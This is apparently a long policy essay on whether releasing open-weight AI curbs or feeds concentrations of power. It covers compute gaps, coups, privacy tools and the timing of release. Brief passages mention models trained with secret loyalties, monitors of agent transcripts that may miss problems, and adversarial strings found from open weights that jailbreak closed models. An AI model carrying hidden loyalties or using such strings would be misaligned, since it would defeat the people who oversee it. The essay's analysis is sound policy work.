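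The returns diminish quickly, since 250 times the attempts solved only about 3.5 times as many problems. The method also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Automatic tests did this for the software repairs, but extra attempts help much less when nobody can tell which one is right. An attacker can usually tell, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that a company that trains its own models can use twice the compute to run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output can more than double if prices stay the same. If the better model gets 20% more done with the same running compute, output rises to 2.4 times its original level. Someone who only runs a published model can also double their output with twice the compute, but has to wait for another developer to release a better model to get the extra 20%.

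The largest users already run far more AI agents than any volunteer group. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. (Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.) In one hour, 30,000 agents do 30,000 hours of work, which would take a citizens' group running one copy of an equally good model about 3.4 years.

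That comparison understates what the group can do. The group may need to check only one contract or secure one website, while Anthropic's agents are building a whole company's products. It could also rent more copies for a week when needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap on an AI research problem, using 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. A small university could afford $18,000, but it would also need access to a model that good.

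### Companies that no longer stop growing

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai argues that AGI, meaning AI that can do all the work people do, will remove one of the main limits on the size of companies. Many industries already favour large firms, for example because a big firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales. But people inside a large firm pursue their own interests, hide information and have to monitor one another, and the resulting costs grow faster than the number of employees. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs who might need to coordinate, while 10,000 people form about 50 million. At some point the extra cost outweighs the savings from size.

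If copies of one AI did all the work and shared the chief executive's aims, most of this cost would disappear. Dai expects such companies to grow much bigger. He also thinks a country might put its whole economy under one AI, possibly controlled by a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused.

This argument holds even with open weights, because a million people with one copy each still have different interests. But Dai has also suggested that separate AIs may be able to coordinate much more easily than people can. If he is right, small organisations could use their AIs to act together, and the large company would lose some of its advantage.

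There is a little evidence that a few people can manage many AI workers. Mint reports that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that only about 50 cases a week reach a person. A manager of 30,000 people would have more problems than that to deal with. But these are safety reviews, and the low number could mean that the monitors miss things. Ordinary supervision still takes a lot of work, since human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In one of the company's scenarios, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and people still set the direction.

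The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a related conclusion about income by modelling an economy with AGI and ever more compute. In the model's long run, wages converge to what it would cost to reproduce a person's work on a computer, and labour's share of national income tends to zero. This result is theoretical, but if the world came close to it, nearly all income would go to the owners of compute and other capital, and a free copy of the weights would do little for people who owned neither.

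### Coups from above and below

Dominance can also be political. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI could replace many of them. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys only him, or someone at an AI company might train secret loyalties into models that the government later uses. A small group might also have sole access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking or planning.

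They recommend sharing powerful capabilities with several independent parties to prevent that last situation. They also want governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. For instance, if a president's security agencies had the best hacking model, the legislature's security staff would have it too. This is much closer to trusted access than to publishing the weights. An open model released six months later would be too late to stop a coup that takes a week.

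Spreading the same capability further can make some coups easier. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview spread, it will take fewer people to disrupt important digital infrastructure, and a small group might time the disruption to exploit the confusion. An open hacking model may greatly help a few conspirators who have no army, while adding little for a general who controls one. Sharing the capability with only a legislature and a handful of other institutions gives most of the protection against the general without arming the conspirators.

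### Enough compute or equal compute

In reply to the figures on compute, supporters of broad access make a good argument that a defender with less compute than an attacker can still make domination too difficult to be worthwhile. Whether this works depends on the kind of contest.

The constructed model of a program with 100 flaws, used earlier for equal efforts, can be extended to unequal ones. Suppose the defender searches with effort x and repairs everything it finds, while the attacker searches r times as hard. The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

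100 × (1 − e^(−rx)) × e^(−x)

| Defender's effort (x) | Attacker's effort is equal | 10 times as great | 1,000 times as great |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 57.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.7 | 25.0 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Once a defender has enough compute to find and fix flaws thoroughly, the ratio between its compute and the attacker's hardly matters. Such a defender loses almost nothing when the attacker's compute grows a thousandfold, because the attacker can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists. The same growth would be disastrous for a defender who has barely searched, who would lose nearly everything.

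A defender with many things to protect will find it harder to put enough effort into each. A group that divides an effort of 3 equally among 30 programs puts only 0.1 into each. But thousands of groups use the same programs, so one thorough search for flaws by the maintainers can protect all those groups. Pooling the work helps a small charity far more than a copy of the weights would, but it depends on prompt repairs, which volunteer projects rarely manage.

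Other contests depend on the ratio of the two sides' compute. If two groups compete for the same customers, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute, a group with a tenth of its rival's compute wins one time in 11. Giving both groups ten times as much compute doesn't change those odds. Races to make a discovery first are often like this, and financial trading can be too.

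In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask whether rich owners with even better AI would crush everyone with merely good AI. They think extra intelligence helps enormously in winner-take-all contests, but much less when success depends on a particular piece of information or a slow physical process. They know of no general argument that settles which case is more important.

The claim that spreading tools prevents monopoly is therefore strongest in security. Open tools and a moderate amount of compute could make it much harder for a company or a state to gain control over everyone by hacking. They do much less to stop a company from winning most of the market, because that depends more on who has the most compute.

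### Prices and the power to cut people off

An open model also limits what the owner of a better closed model can charge. Suppose running the open model costs $2 per task, and the closed model's better work is worth another $3 to the customer. The closed model's owner can charge up to $5. If the open model didn't exist and no other company competed, the owner could charge as much as the task was worth to the customer.

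The limit gets weaker as the gap in quality grows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that the leading models are now nearly indistinguishable and that open-weight models are "more competitive than ever", so the limit should be fairly strong for ordinary work. It is weaker for the most advanced hacking, where open models were about half a year behind in October 2026. Drago and Laine worry particularly about AI that costs about $20,000 a year, which a company would pay to replace an employee but most individuals couldn't afford. They expect open models to keep prices from staying that high for long.

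Open weights don't limit the price of compute. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the rise to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. That raises the cost of running an open model too. A company that owned most of the chips could charge its customers through chip rent instead of model fees.

Protection against being cut off is more reliable. When the American government's June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut down two models, customers who already had an open model on their own machines could carry on. Someone who rents machines can lose them too, but can usually take the same weights to another provider, whereas a user of a closed model who moves has to start again with a different model. Users of an open model gain this independence even if the model is worse. People who never run it also benefit, because a supplier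 has less reason to threaten customers who could leave.

### Diffusion as a way to keep people useful

Drago and Laine make a broader case for spreading AI. Their "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments and companies will lose their reasons to care about ordinary people once AI does the work people used to do. This resembles the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil income has little need for productive citizens.

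They propose three steps, and the order matters to their argument. First, people should avert catastrophes by building defensive technology, because a disaster would frighten governments into centralising control of AI. Then developers should diffuse tools that make people more productive, so that the powerful continue to need them. Finally, countries should strengthen their democracies, for example by making courts and legislatures work faster. The first step resembles Buterin's programme, which they cite, and they share his view that good defences make liberty easier to keep.

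They don't assume that weights are enough. Their list of useful technology includes cheap local hardware, ways to train a model across many scattered computers, easy ways to adapt a model to a business's own knowledge, and tools that help people keep control of their data. They admit that good chips are very expensive for now. Large providers also run models more cheaply than a household could, because they can combine requests from many users and keep their chips busy.

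Drago and Laine's plan depends on a period in which people working with AI outperform AI working alone. On the trend they used in 2025, it would take almost seven years before AI could complete tasks that take a person a month with 80% reliability, and they expected messy real-world work to take longer. Progress since then has been faster. The Next Web reports that AI might handle tasks lasting weeks in 2027 if the newer trend holds, though the usual version of that measure requires success only half the time. Drago and Laine say their fix won't last forever. They want the period to last long enough for more people to own part of the AI economy before their work loses its value.

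### Public compute, access rights and competition rules

If weights alone aren't enough, governments could buy compute for people who can't afford it, but they would struggle to match the companies. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. The largest system of March 2025 had hardware costing about $7 billion. If the trend continues, the largest in 2030 will cost $200 billion.

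Providing enough compute for defence is much more realistic. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per H100, $1 billion a year would rent about 38,000 H100s nonstop. That is 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it could be enough to search a lot of widely used software thoroughly. Some of the money should pay for maintainers' time, because fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Public compute also gives the government power over whoever depends on it, so an independent body should allocate it under published rules, and critics of the government should be able to use it.

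Governments could also create a right of access. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, compares AI to railways, telecommunications and electricity in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). Governments have often required companies in those industries to serve every customer on similar terms. A similar duty for AI could stop a cloud company from refusing to run a competitor's model, but it would conflict with vetting customers if it also covered dangerous tools. The law could let providers refuse customers for published safety reasons and give those customers a quick appeal.

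Competition rules would address the conflict of interest that arises when a company rents chips to its rivals. Regulators could forbid the company from giving its own model better prices or earlier access to new chips, and could review long-term deals that reserve a large share of capacity. They could also require cloud companies to let customers move their data and adapted models elsewhere without heavy fees. These rules would make open weights more valuable, because being free to switch providers helps little if the others are full or the current one charges too much for leaving. The rules wouldn't remove the economies of scale Dai describes, and splitting up a very efficient company could raise the price of its services.

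### When restriction makes the problem worse

Restricting models can itself concentrate power. Konwinski takes the danger of misuse seriously but objects that a handful of private companies are starting to decide who may work with the best models and which research is allowed. He has a commercial interest in this, since Databricks sells services for running open models. Governments can abuse the same control. The IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025) describes a recentralising China where politics influences which firms get licences, credit and contracts.

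Drago and Laine, citing the historian Robert Higgs, add that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency. They think governments would centralise AI quickly after a terrorist attack that clearly used it. People who fear central control therefore have a reason to support some restrictions now. If keeping a virus-designing model private prevents such an attack, it may also prevent a much harsher clampdown.

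Whether a restriction reduces concentration also depends on whom it binds. Drago and Laine accept that limiting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states would reduce it. A law that applied only to the largest data centres would do the same within a country, but a law that required every small developer to buy an expensive licence would help the companies that could afford one.

### Measuring the compute gap

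Researchers could test how much the compute gap matters by giving attackers and defenders the same open model, then counting successful break-ins when attackers have 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times the defenders' compute. They would then repeat the whole test with ten times as much compute for the defenders, because the constructed model predicts that a defender with enough compute will stop losing ground. The defenders should have to keep their services running and wait a realistic time for repairs.

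Software would probably give the most encouraging results. The same experiment should also cover contests to persuade the same voters or win the same customers, where the ratio may matter much more. For the economic claim, researchers could compare prices and the number of customers who switch before and after an open model catches up with a closed one, allowing for the general fall in the cost of running models.

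If break-ins level off as the attacker's budget grows, open weights and a fixed amount of public compute could protect most people against coercion by hacking, however large the biggest companies became. If they keep rising, no affordable public budget would keep up, and governments that wanted to prevent domination would have to limit the largest owners of compute directly.

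## Citizens' tools for privacy and for watching the powerful

People who can't afford a data centre may still want AI to protect them from the companies and governments that own one. They could use it to keep their data private, resist surveillance, or check what officials do with public money and power, but they need more than a good model to do so.

| Use | What it needs besides a model | What can defeat it |
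|---|---|---|
| Keeping one's own data private | Hardware that the person controls or can verify | Somebody else already has the data |
| Resisting surveillance | A defence that people can change later, and a way to distribute it | Better recognition software, or a distributor that withdraws the tool |
| Auditing institutions | Records, a legal right to see them, and somebody who can act on the findings | Secrecy, inaction or retaliation |

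### Keeping data private

The simplest way to keep a conversation with an AI private is to run the model at home. In Buterin's story about 2042, a person with an immune condition has an assistant that recommends venues with safe air. The assistant runs locally, so no AI company has to learn about the condition.

The main constraint on running a model on one's own computer is memory. A model's weights take up roughly as many bytes as its number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At four bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card, but a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, which is too much for one. Models that run on such a card are about a year or less behind the best, so they are probably good enough for most private tasks. Over three years, a $2,500 card costs about $70 a month before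 electricity, compared with about $20 for a typical chatbot subscription. Privacy is also incomplete if the model searches the web, because the search company sees the queries.

People without such hardware can use a model on someone else's server in a secure mode. The server's chip encrypts the program's memory, so even the server's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The user's device first checks a signed report of which software the chip is running. If the report matches software that outsiders have inspected, the device sends the question in a form that only that software can decrypt. The secure mode usually slows a large model only slightly. Its weakness is that someone with physical access to the server may be able to break the encryption. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server chips with equipment that cost under $1,000. An intruder would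 struggle to do this inside a data centre, but the company that runs the data centre wouldn't, and a government might order it to.

A simple game shows how a zero-knowledge proof can establish a fact without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that seem identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

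(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

After 20 correct answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

A phone can use the same idea to prove within seconds that a signed identity document shows its owner is over 18, without revealing the owner's name or birthday. Proofs about AI take far more computation. In 2024, researchers needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had processed one input correctly, while the model itself takes about a second to process an input. Methods have improved since, but proving every answer would still take much more computation than producing it. A proof about a document also depends on the document's issuer, so this method doesn't help people whose government refuses to issue them a document.

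Buterin also mentions Cursive, an app that finds people's shared interests by computing on encrypted data. Such computation works for short lists but is still very slow for large language models.

These methods protect only the data a person still controls. A bank or phone company already has a lot of information about its customers, and running a model at home doesn't delete any of it.

### Cloaking photographs

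Facial-recognition companies build their systems from photographs collected on the web and sell access to police forces and sometimes to private individuals. Fawkes, a free program released in July 2020, alters a user's pictures before they are posted. People barely notice the changes, but a recognition model trained on the altered pictures learns misleading features and should then fail to identify the user in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera.

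*Fawkes* (2020) reports 100% protection against the facial recognition systems that Microsoft, Amazon and Face++ offered at the time. It acknowledges that a later technique might expose pictures people had already cloaked.

That happened within a year. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. Against an older recognition model, cloaking worked: the model got cloaked people wrong 55 to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. They then defeated the tools in two ways:

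- **Training against the cloak.** Anyone could use the tools, so they made cloaked copies of other people's pictures and taught the model to treat the cloaked and ordinary versions alike. Its error rate for cloaked people fell to the average for everyone.
- **Waiting.** MagFace, a recognition model from March 2021, identified people despite Fawkes, although nobody had built it to do so. LowKey held up against MagFace but failed against an adapted version of CLIP, an OpenAI image model that came out in the same month as LowKey.

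Updating the cloak doesn't protect old pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a recognition model that the newer version of Fawkes could fool every time. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, the model was wrong only 6% of the time. Even one uncloaked picture greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have uncloaked pictures online.

The tests used tidy collections of pictures and only one cloaked person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it is in practice. But the main argument doesn't depend on those details. The owner has to choose a cloak before posting the picture, while the company can keep the picture and try every method invented later. If there is a 30% chance each year that somebody finds a way around a particular cloak, the chance that it still works after 10 years is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. That matters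 because software trained on someone's face at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against this use of their photos, since technical tools can't protect them. They add that cloaking may leave some users worse off by leading them to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

Citizens sometimes benefit from acting second. Someone who changes their appearance in front of a camera can adapt to the recognition system already in use, but if the camera's owner keeps the recording, a later system may still identify them. Data that never leaves a person's home is safer because nobody else has a copy to analyse later.

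### Depending on an app store

A tool for avoiding surveillance also has to reach its users. ICEBlock, an iPhone app launched in April 2025, let people alert other users within five miles to sightings of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Its creator, Joshua Aaron, said it had more than a million users. On 2 October, Attorney General Pam Bondi's office demanded that Apple remove it, and Apple blocked further downloads the same day. Apple told Aaron that people could use the location reports to harm officers.

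Grantham-Philips, O'Brien and Chan (2025) report in *ICEBlock creator devastated by Google, Apple decision to remove app* that Google soon removed similar apps from its store. They also note that in 2019, Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters were using to track the police, under Chinese pressure.

StopICE.Net, which had over 500,000 subscribers at the time, was harder to suppress because it sends its alerts through a website and text messages. But it also had an Instagram account, and the Department of Homeland Security subpoenaed Instagram's owner, Meta, for the account's data. StopICE.Net challenged the subpoena, which was on hold in early October 2025 until a judge could hear the case. A tool that avoids one company's control may therefore still expose its operators through data that another company holds.

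### Checking receipts in Brazil

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, reimburses its members for expenses such as meals and fuel. In 2016, volunteers started Operação Serenata de Amor to check these expense claims with a program called Rosie. As LATINNO's *Operation "Love Serenade"* explains, Rosie estimates the probability that a claim is irregular and lists the reasons. Volunteers then review the flagged claims and file complaints under Brazil's access-to-information law. Open Knowledge Brasil, which runs the project, publishes Rosie's findings on a public website and has extended the work to the Senate.

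HackerNoon, a site that publishes technology writers, reports that more than 3 million receipts yielded about 8,000 suspicious cases, including 13 meals claimed for a single day. At a minute per receipt, one person working full-time would need about 25 years to read them all, but less than four weeks to read only the 8,000.

The consequences were more modest. Press reports from the project's early years describe some deputies repaying small sums. Volunteers can complain, but they can't compel repayment or inspect bank records to see where the money went.

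A criminal investigation into the same allowance shows what those powers add. In December 2025, Brazil's federal police were investigating whether deputies had used shell companies to divert money through fictitious or irregular rental contracts. Correio Braziliense (2025) reports that a Supreme Court judge authorised the operation and lifted the secrecy of the deputies' bank records, and that police found 430,000 reais in cash at one deputy's official residence. The deputies deny wrongdoing, and no reports link the investigation to Rosie. An invoice from a shell company can look normal, so a program that reads only receipts will probably catch careless claims more often than planned fraud.

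### Emails and videos

In November 2025, a committee of the US Congress released about 20,000 pages from the estate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two programmers used AI to extract the emails and built Jmail, a website where anyone can search them like an ordinary inbox. AI made the documents much easier to use, but the public had them only because Congress had the power to demand them from the estate.

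Citizens can also make their own records. Eyes Up, an app by Mark Hodges of Indiana, stores hundreds of users' videos of immigration enforcement, mainly to preserve evidence, according to MacTech's *Court says the U.S. government can’t make Apple remove ICE reporting apps* (2026). Apple approved the app in August 2025 but removed it in October along with ICEBlock, saying that it broke a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Less than two weeks later, Facebook shut down a group of about 100,000 people who shared sightings and videos of ICE in Chicago. Law&Crime's *Trump admin violated First Amendment* reports that moderators had previously removed only five of the group's tens of thousands of posts and comments.

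### Reciprocal transparency

The science-fiction writer David Brin has argued since the 1990s that citizens should respond to surveillance by watching those who watch them. P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society* gives two examples of this "reciprocal transparency": if police use cameras to watch the public, the public should be able to watch police stations, and if credit bureaus sell people's data, those people should know who buys it.

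In *Akademos*, Brin calls blinding the powerful a futile goal. One reason is that people can hardly check that somebody else doesn't know something, though they can easily check whether they know it themselves. The failure of Fawkes fits this, since its users couldn't tell whether a company's secret model recognised them. Brin still accepts secrecy where disclosure could do serious harm, such as for psychiatric records or the location of a shelter for battered women.

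The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. A police officer who sees a citizen's identity card can search databases and create a record, while the citizen who sees the officer's card can do very little. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent:

value of information = (amount of information)^power

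Suppose the value of information is the amount someone holds raised to an exponent that represents their power, which is 1 for a citizen and 2 for the police. With 10 units of information each, the values are 10 and 100. If both get 20 units, the values are 20 and 400, so the same increase in information widens the gap between them from 90 to 380.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replies that citizens can gain power by joining organisations, and that a society can set powerful groups against one another. He also says that judges throw out the arrests of people who record the police "every time", a strong claim for which he gives no figures. Schneier agrees with him about recording officials. He describes a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. Prosecutors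 then offered the suspect seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

Brin and Schneier disagree about whether ordinary people should become more visible too. Schneier's argument is better, because an institution can do much more with a citizen's secrets than the citizen can do with the institution's. Brin partly answers this in The Christian Science Monitor's *Snooping vs. privacy*, where he proposes limiting what the authorities may do with what they see. But citizens can enforce such limits only if they can find out when officials break them.

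The Eyes Up case is a good test because the government tried to stop people from watching its officials. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, sued in February 2026 on behalf of Hodges and the Facebook group's founder. In April, Judge Jorge Alonso found that they were likely to win. He wrote that officials had "demanded, rather than requested" the removals and had hinted at prosecution, according to Indiana Public Media's *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites* (2026). In November the government agreed to a permanent order against such pressure, as Singh reports in *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group*.

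That supports Brin, since an organisation and a court restrained the government. But the permanent order came more than 13 months after Apple removed the app. La Nación's *Revés para Trump* notes that the order covers only the app and the group in the lawsuit, and doesn't require Apple or Facebook to restore them. Eyes Up was still available on its own website and on Google Play, so Hodges had alternatives that a developer with only an iPhone app wouldn't have.

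A better AI model would not have sped this up. Citizens who audit institutions need a right to usable records, deadlines for releasing them, and protection from punishment for recording officials. App stores could publish every government request to remove an app, along with the reason given. Without independent courts, even good laws may not protect the people who use these tools.

### When the target is a person

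Opponents of wide access can point out that a stalker can use the same tools. A model that searches thousands of official emails can also search everything a woman has posted online and work out where she will be on a given day. If the model runs on the stalker's own machine, no provider can detect the misuse. Cloaking could also help a criminal avoid identification, as *Fawkes* acknowledges.

This objection is serious for tools that identify or follow people, but much weaker for tools that read public accounts. Schneier distinguishes forcing a government to be open, which generally makes power more equal, from forcing ordinary people to be open, which makes it less equal. Access to a tool should therefore depend partly on its target.

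| Use | Target | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Searching expense claims, contracts and official emails | An institution | Open tools and records, with private people's details removed |
| Recording officers at work and keeping the videos | Officials using public power | Open, with bystanders' faces blurred |
| Reporting officers' live locations | Officials whom an attacker could find | Disputed |
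| Identifying a stranger from a photograph | Usually a private person | Restricted and hosted, with a log of every search |

Brin asks who decides which people count as a dangerous elite, and suspects that elites will write the definition and exploit its exceptions. Classifying activities instead of people avoids some of this problem. A deputy's expense claim for a restaurant meal is public business because taxpayers pay for it, but the deputy's medical records are not.

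Sharing officers' live locations can help a family avoid a raid, but it can also help someone who wants to shoot an officer. After a gunman attacked an ICE facility in Dallas in September 2025, officials said that he had searched for tracking apps, but they didn't say whether he had used one. Aaron replied that nobody needs an app to know that ICE officers work at an ICE facility. The attack is therefore weak evidence against ICEBlock, though it shows that officers face real danger. An archive like Eyes Up avoids most of this conflict, because a video can still be useful evidence after the officers have left. Hodges says that Eyes Up doesn't show locations in real time.

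### Testing whether audits work

The number of suspicious receipts doesn't show whether auditing changes how politicians behave. A legislature's critics could test this by randomly dividing its members into two groups. For a year, the software would scan claims from both groups, but volunteers would investigate and publicise flagged claims from only one. Brazil's federal auditors set a precedent for this method in 2003, when they began choosing which municipalities to audit by public lottery.

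Researchers would compare repayments and new suspicious claims in the two groups, and record how many complaints the legislature answered. If members of the first group repaid more and claimed less, free auditing software would be giving citizens some power over them. If the legislature ignored the complaints and nothing else changed, a stronger model would only increase the number of ignored complaints.

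## Whether irreversibility argues against release

A developer can release a withheld tool later but can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Many opponents of release conclude that developers should withhold a tool until someone knows whether it will help attackers more than defenders.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about the most capable general models. It adds that if the developer fixes a flaw in a later version, people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Releasing one model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

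Seger and colleagues recommend that developers keep some of these models closed "at least initially". They say the models may become safe to publish once society is better protected.

### Quasi-option value

The argument comes from environmental economics. Two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, analyze decisions that nobody can reverse. For example, a government considering flooding a valley for a dam doesn't know how much people will value the valley in 20 years. Waiting lets it use whatever it learns, but once it floods the valley, anything it learns will come too late to change the decision.

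Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of being able to use what one learns by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate it as the value of waiting when the decision-maker will learn something minus the value of waiting when it won't. The result is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what it learns. But waiting can be a mistake, since it gives up the benefits of acting sooner. Arrow and Fisher did not claim that irreversible actions are always wrong.

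### A two-period example

A constructed example shows how this works for an AI tool. Suppose a public tool brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is offence-dominant, and in that case releasing it does harm worth 200, whether the release comes early or late. Releasing it now is worth

10 + 10 − (0.1 × 200) = 0

If the developer waits one period, learns the truth and releases the tool only if it is safe, the result is

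0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting gives up the first period's benefits but avoids all the harm. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, a release in the second period would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the developer would do better never to release the tool, and waiting would be worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9.

For a safer tool with a 2% chance of harm, releasing now is worth 16 and waiting is worth 9.8, so releasing now is better. The two choices are equal when the chance of harm is about 5.3%. A developer who ignored what it could learn by waiting would release any tool whose chance of harm is below 10%, so in this example irreversibility changes the decision to release now only for tools whose chance of harm is between about 5.3% and 10%.

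### When waiting loses its advantage

The example assumes that the developer learns the truth and that nobody else releases a similar tool. The table returns to a 10% chance of harm and shows what happens if either assumption fails.

| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| The developer learns the truth | 0 | 9 |
| The developer learns nothing | 0 | 0, since it never releases |
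| A rival publishes an equal tool in the second period anyway | 0 | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| A rival does so, but defenders have used the wait to cut the harm from 200 to 50 | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

If a rival will publish a similar tool anyway, waiting delays the benefits and prevents none of the harm, unless defenders use the time. This is why irreversibility is a weak argument against releasing a tool that other developers will match in about six months, and why Toner cares so much about what people do during an adaptation buffer.

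The developer also rarely learns everything by waiting. Suppose it spends the first period on a test that never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous tools. The test must catch at least 53% of dangerous tools for waiting to be better than releasing now.

Some facts can also be learned only through use. Fisher and Hanemann point out that biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down, but an oil company can't be sure there is oil under the sea until it drills. They write that the case for some development gets stronger if acting is the only way to get the information. How much development is necessary matters a great deal, since a few exploratory wells may be enough.

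Hosted access lets a developer learn whether a tool is dangerous before releasing its weights. Suppose the developer offers the tool on its own servers in the first period, which brings half the usual benefit and reveals whether the tool is dangerous. If it is, the developer shuts it down after harm worth 10. This plan is worth 5 − 1 + 9 = 13, counting the first-period benefit, the expected harm and the expected later benefit. That is more than either releasing the weights now or keeping the tool secret. The choice between releasing and waiting matters much less if people can use the tool in the meantime.

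### When the gatekeeper can't be removed

Delaying release leaves control of an AI tool with whoever already has it. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, warns in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing of AI development may itself be "impossible to undo". People with full access to a powerful model can use it to build the next one, so companies that already have licences would get further ahead. Newcomers would need permission from a licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world. Howard would regulate dangerous uses of AI instead.

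Howard also argues that restrictions can't work, because people will steal models or train their own by pooling home computers. If that were completely true, no gatekeeper could keep a monopoly for long. He answers that the rich and the unscrupulous would get the models while everyone else went without.

Environmental economists face the same problem. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". Greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a power company that installs expensive filters can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger depends on the kind and amount of uncertainty. In Pindyck's first model, where the cut in emissions is permanent and its costs can't be recovered,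 greater uncertainty about future damage makes it better to wait longer before imposing the cut. Uncertainty can therefore favour delaying a restriction as well as delaying a release.

In the two-period example, suppose that waiting carries a chance q that the gatekeeper entrenches itself, at a cost of 200. Waiting is then worth

9 − 200q

Releasing now is still worth zero, so it becomes the better choice once q passes 4.5%. At 6%, waiting is worth −3.

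This calculation assumes, in favor of release, that publishing the weights completely removes the danger of entrenchment. A company that owns most of the computing power might still dominate. If the chance of entrenchment is 6% with waiting and 4% after a release, only the two-point difference counts against waiting, and waiting is better by 5.

Past restrictions give a little evidence about q. The American government eventually lifted most of its controls on encryption and all of those on Anthropic's models, so restrictions can end when companies and voters are free to oppose them. These cases are much weaker evidence about a gatekeeper with an AI good enough to help it seize power.

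The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government limits on open models now pose a greater risk to innovation and liberty than the models pose to security. Even if that is right, passing a harmful law is a serious but reversible mistake if the legislature can repeal it after two years.

Governments can lower q by making it harder for a temporary delay to become permanent. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. A company then couldn't simply keep postponing the decision, though the evaluators would also become gatekeepers.

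### When any one developer can release

The example so far has only one developer deciding whether to release. If many developers can release similar tools, the one with the most favourable opinion of release decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases, even if all the developers want only what is best for the world.

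One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. If V is negative, the chance that at least one person thinks it is positive is

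1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(−V) is the chance that a single person's error is too small to make the harmful action look good. Suppose the true value of releasing a model is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly release the model 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. Sotos used the same arithmetic for people who might want to cause a catastrophe, but here nobody means any harm.

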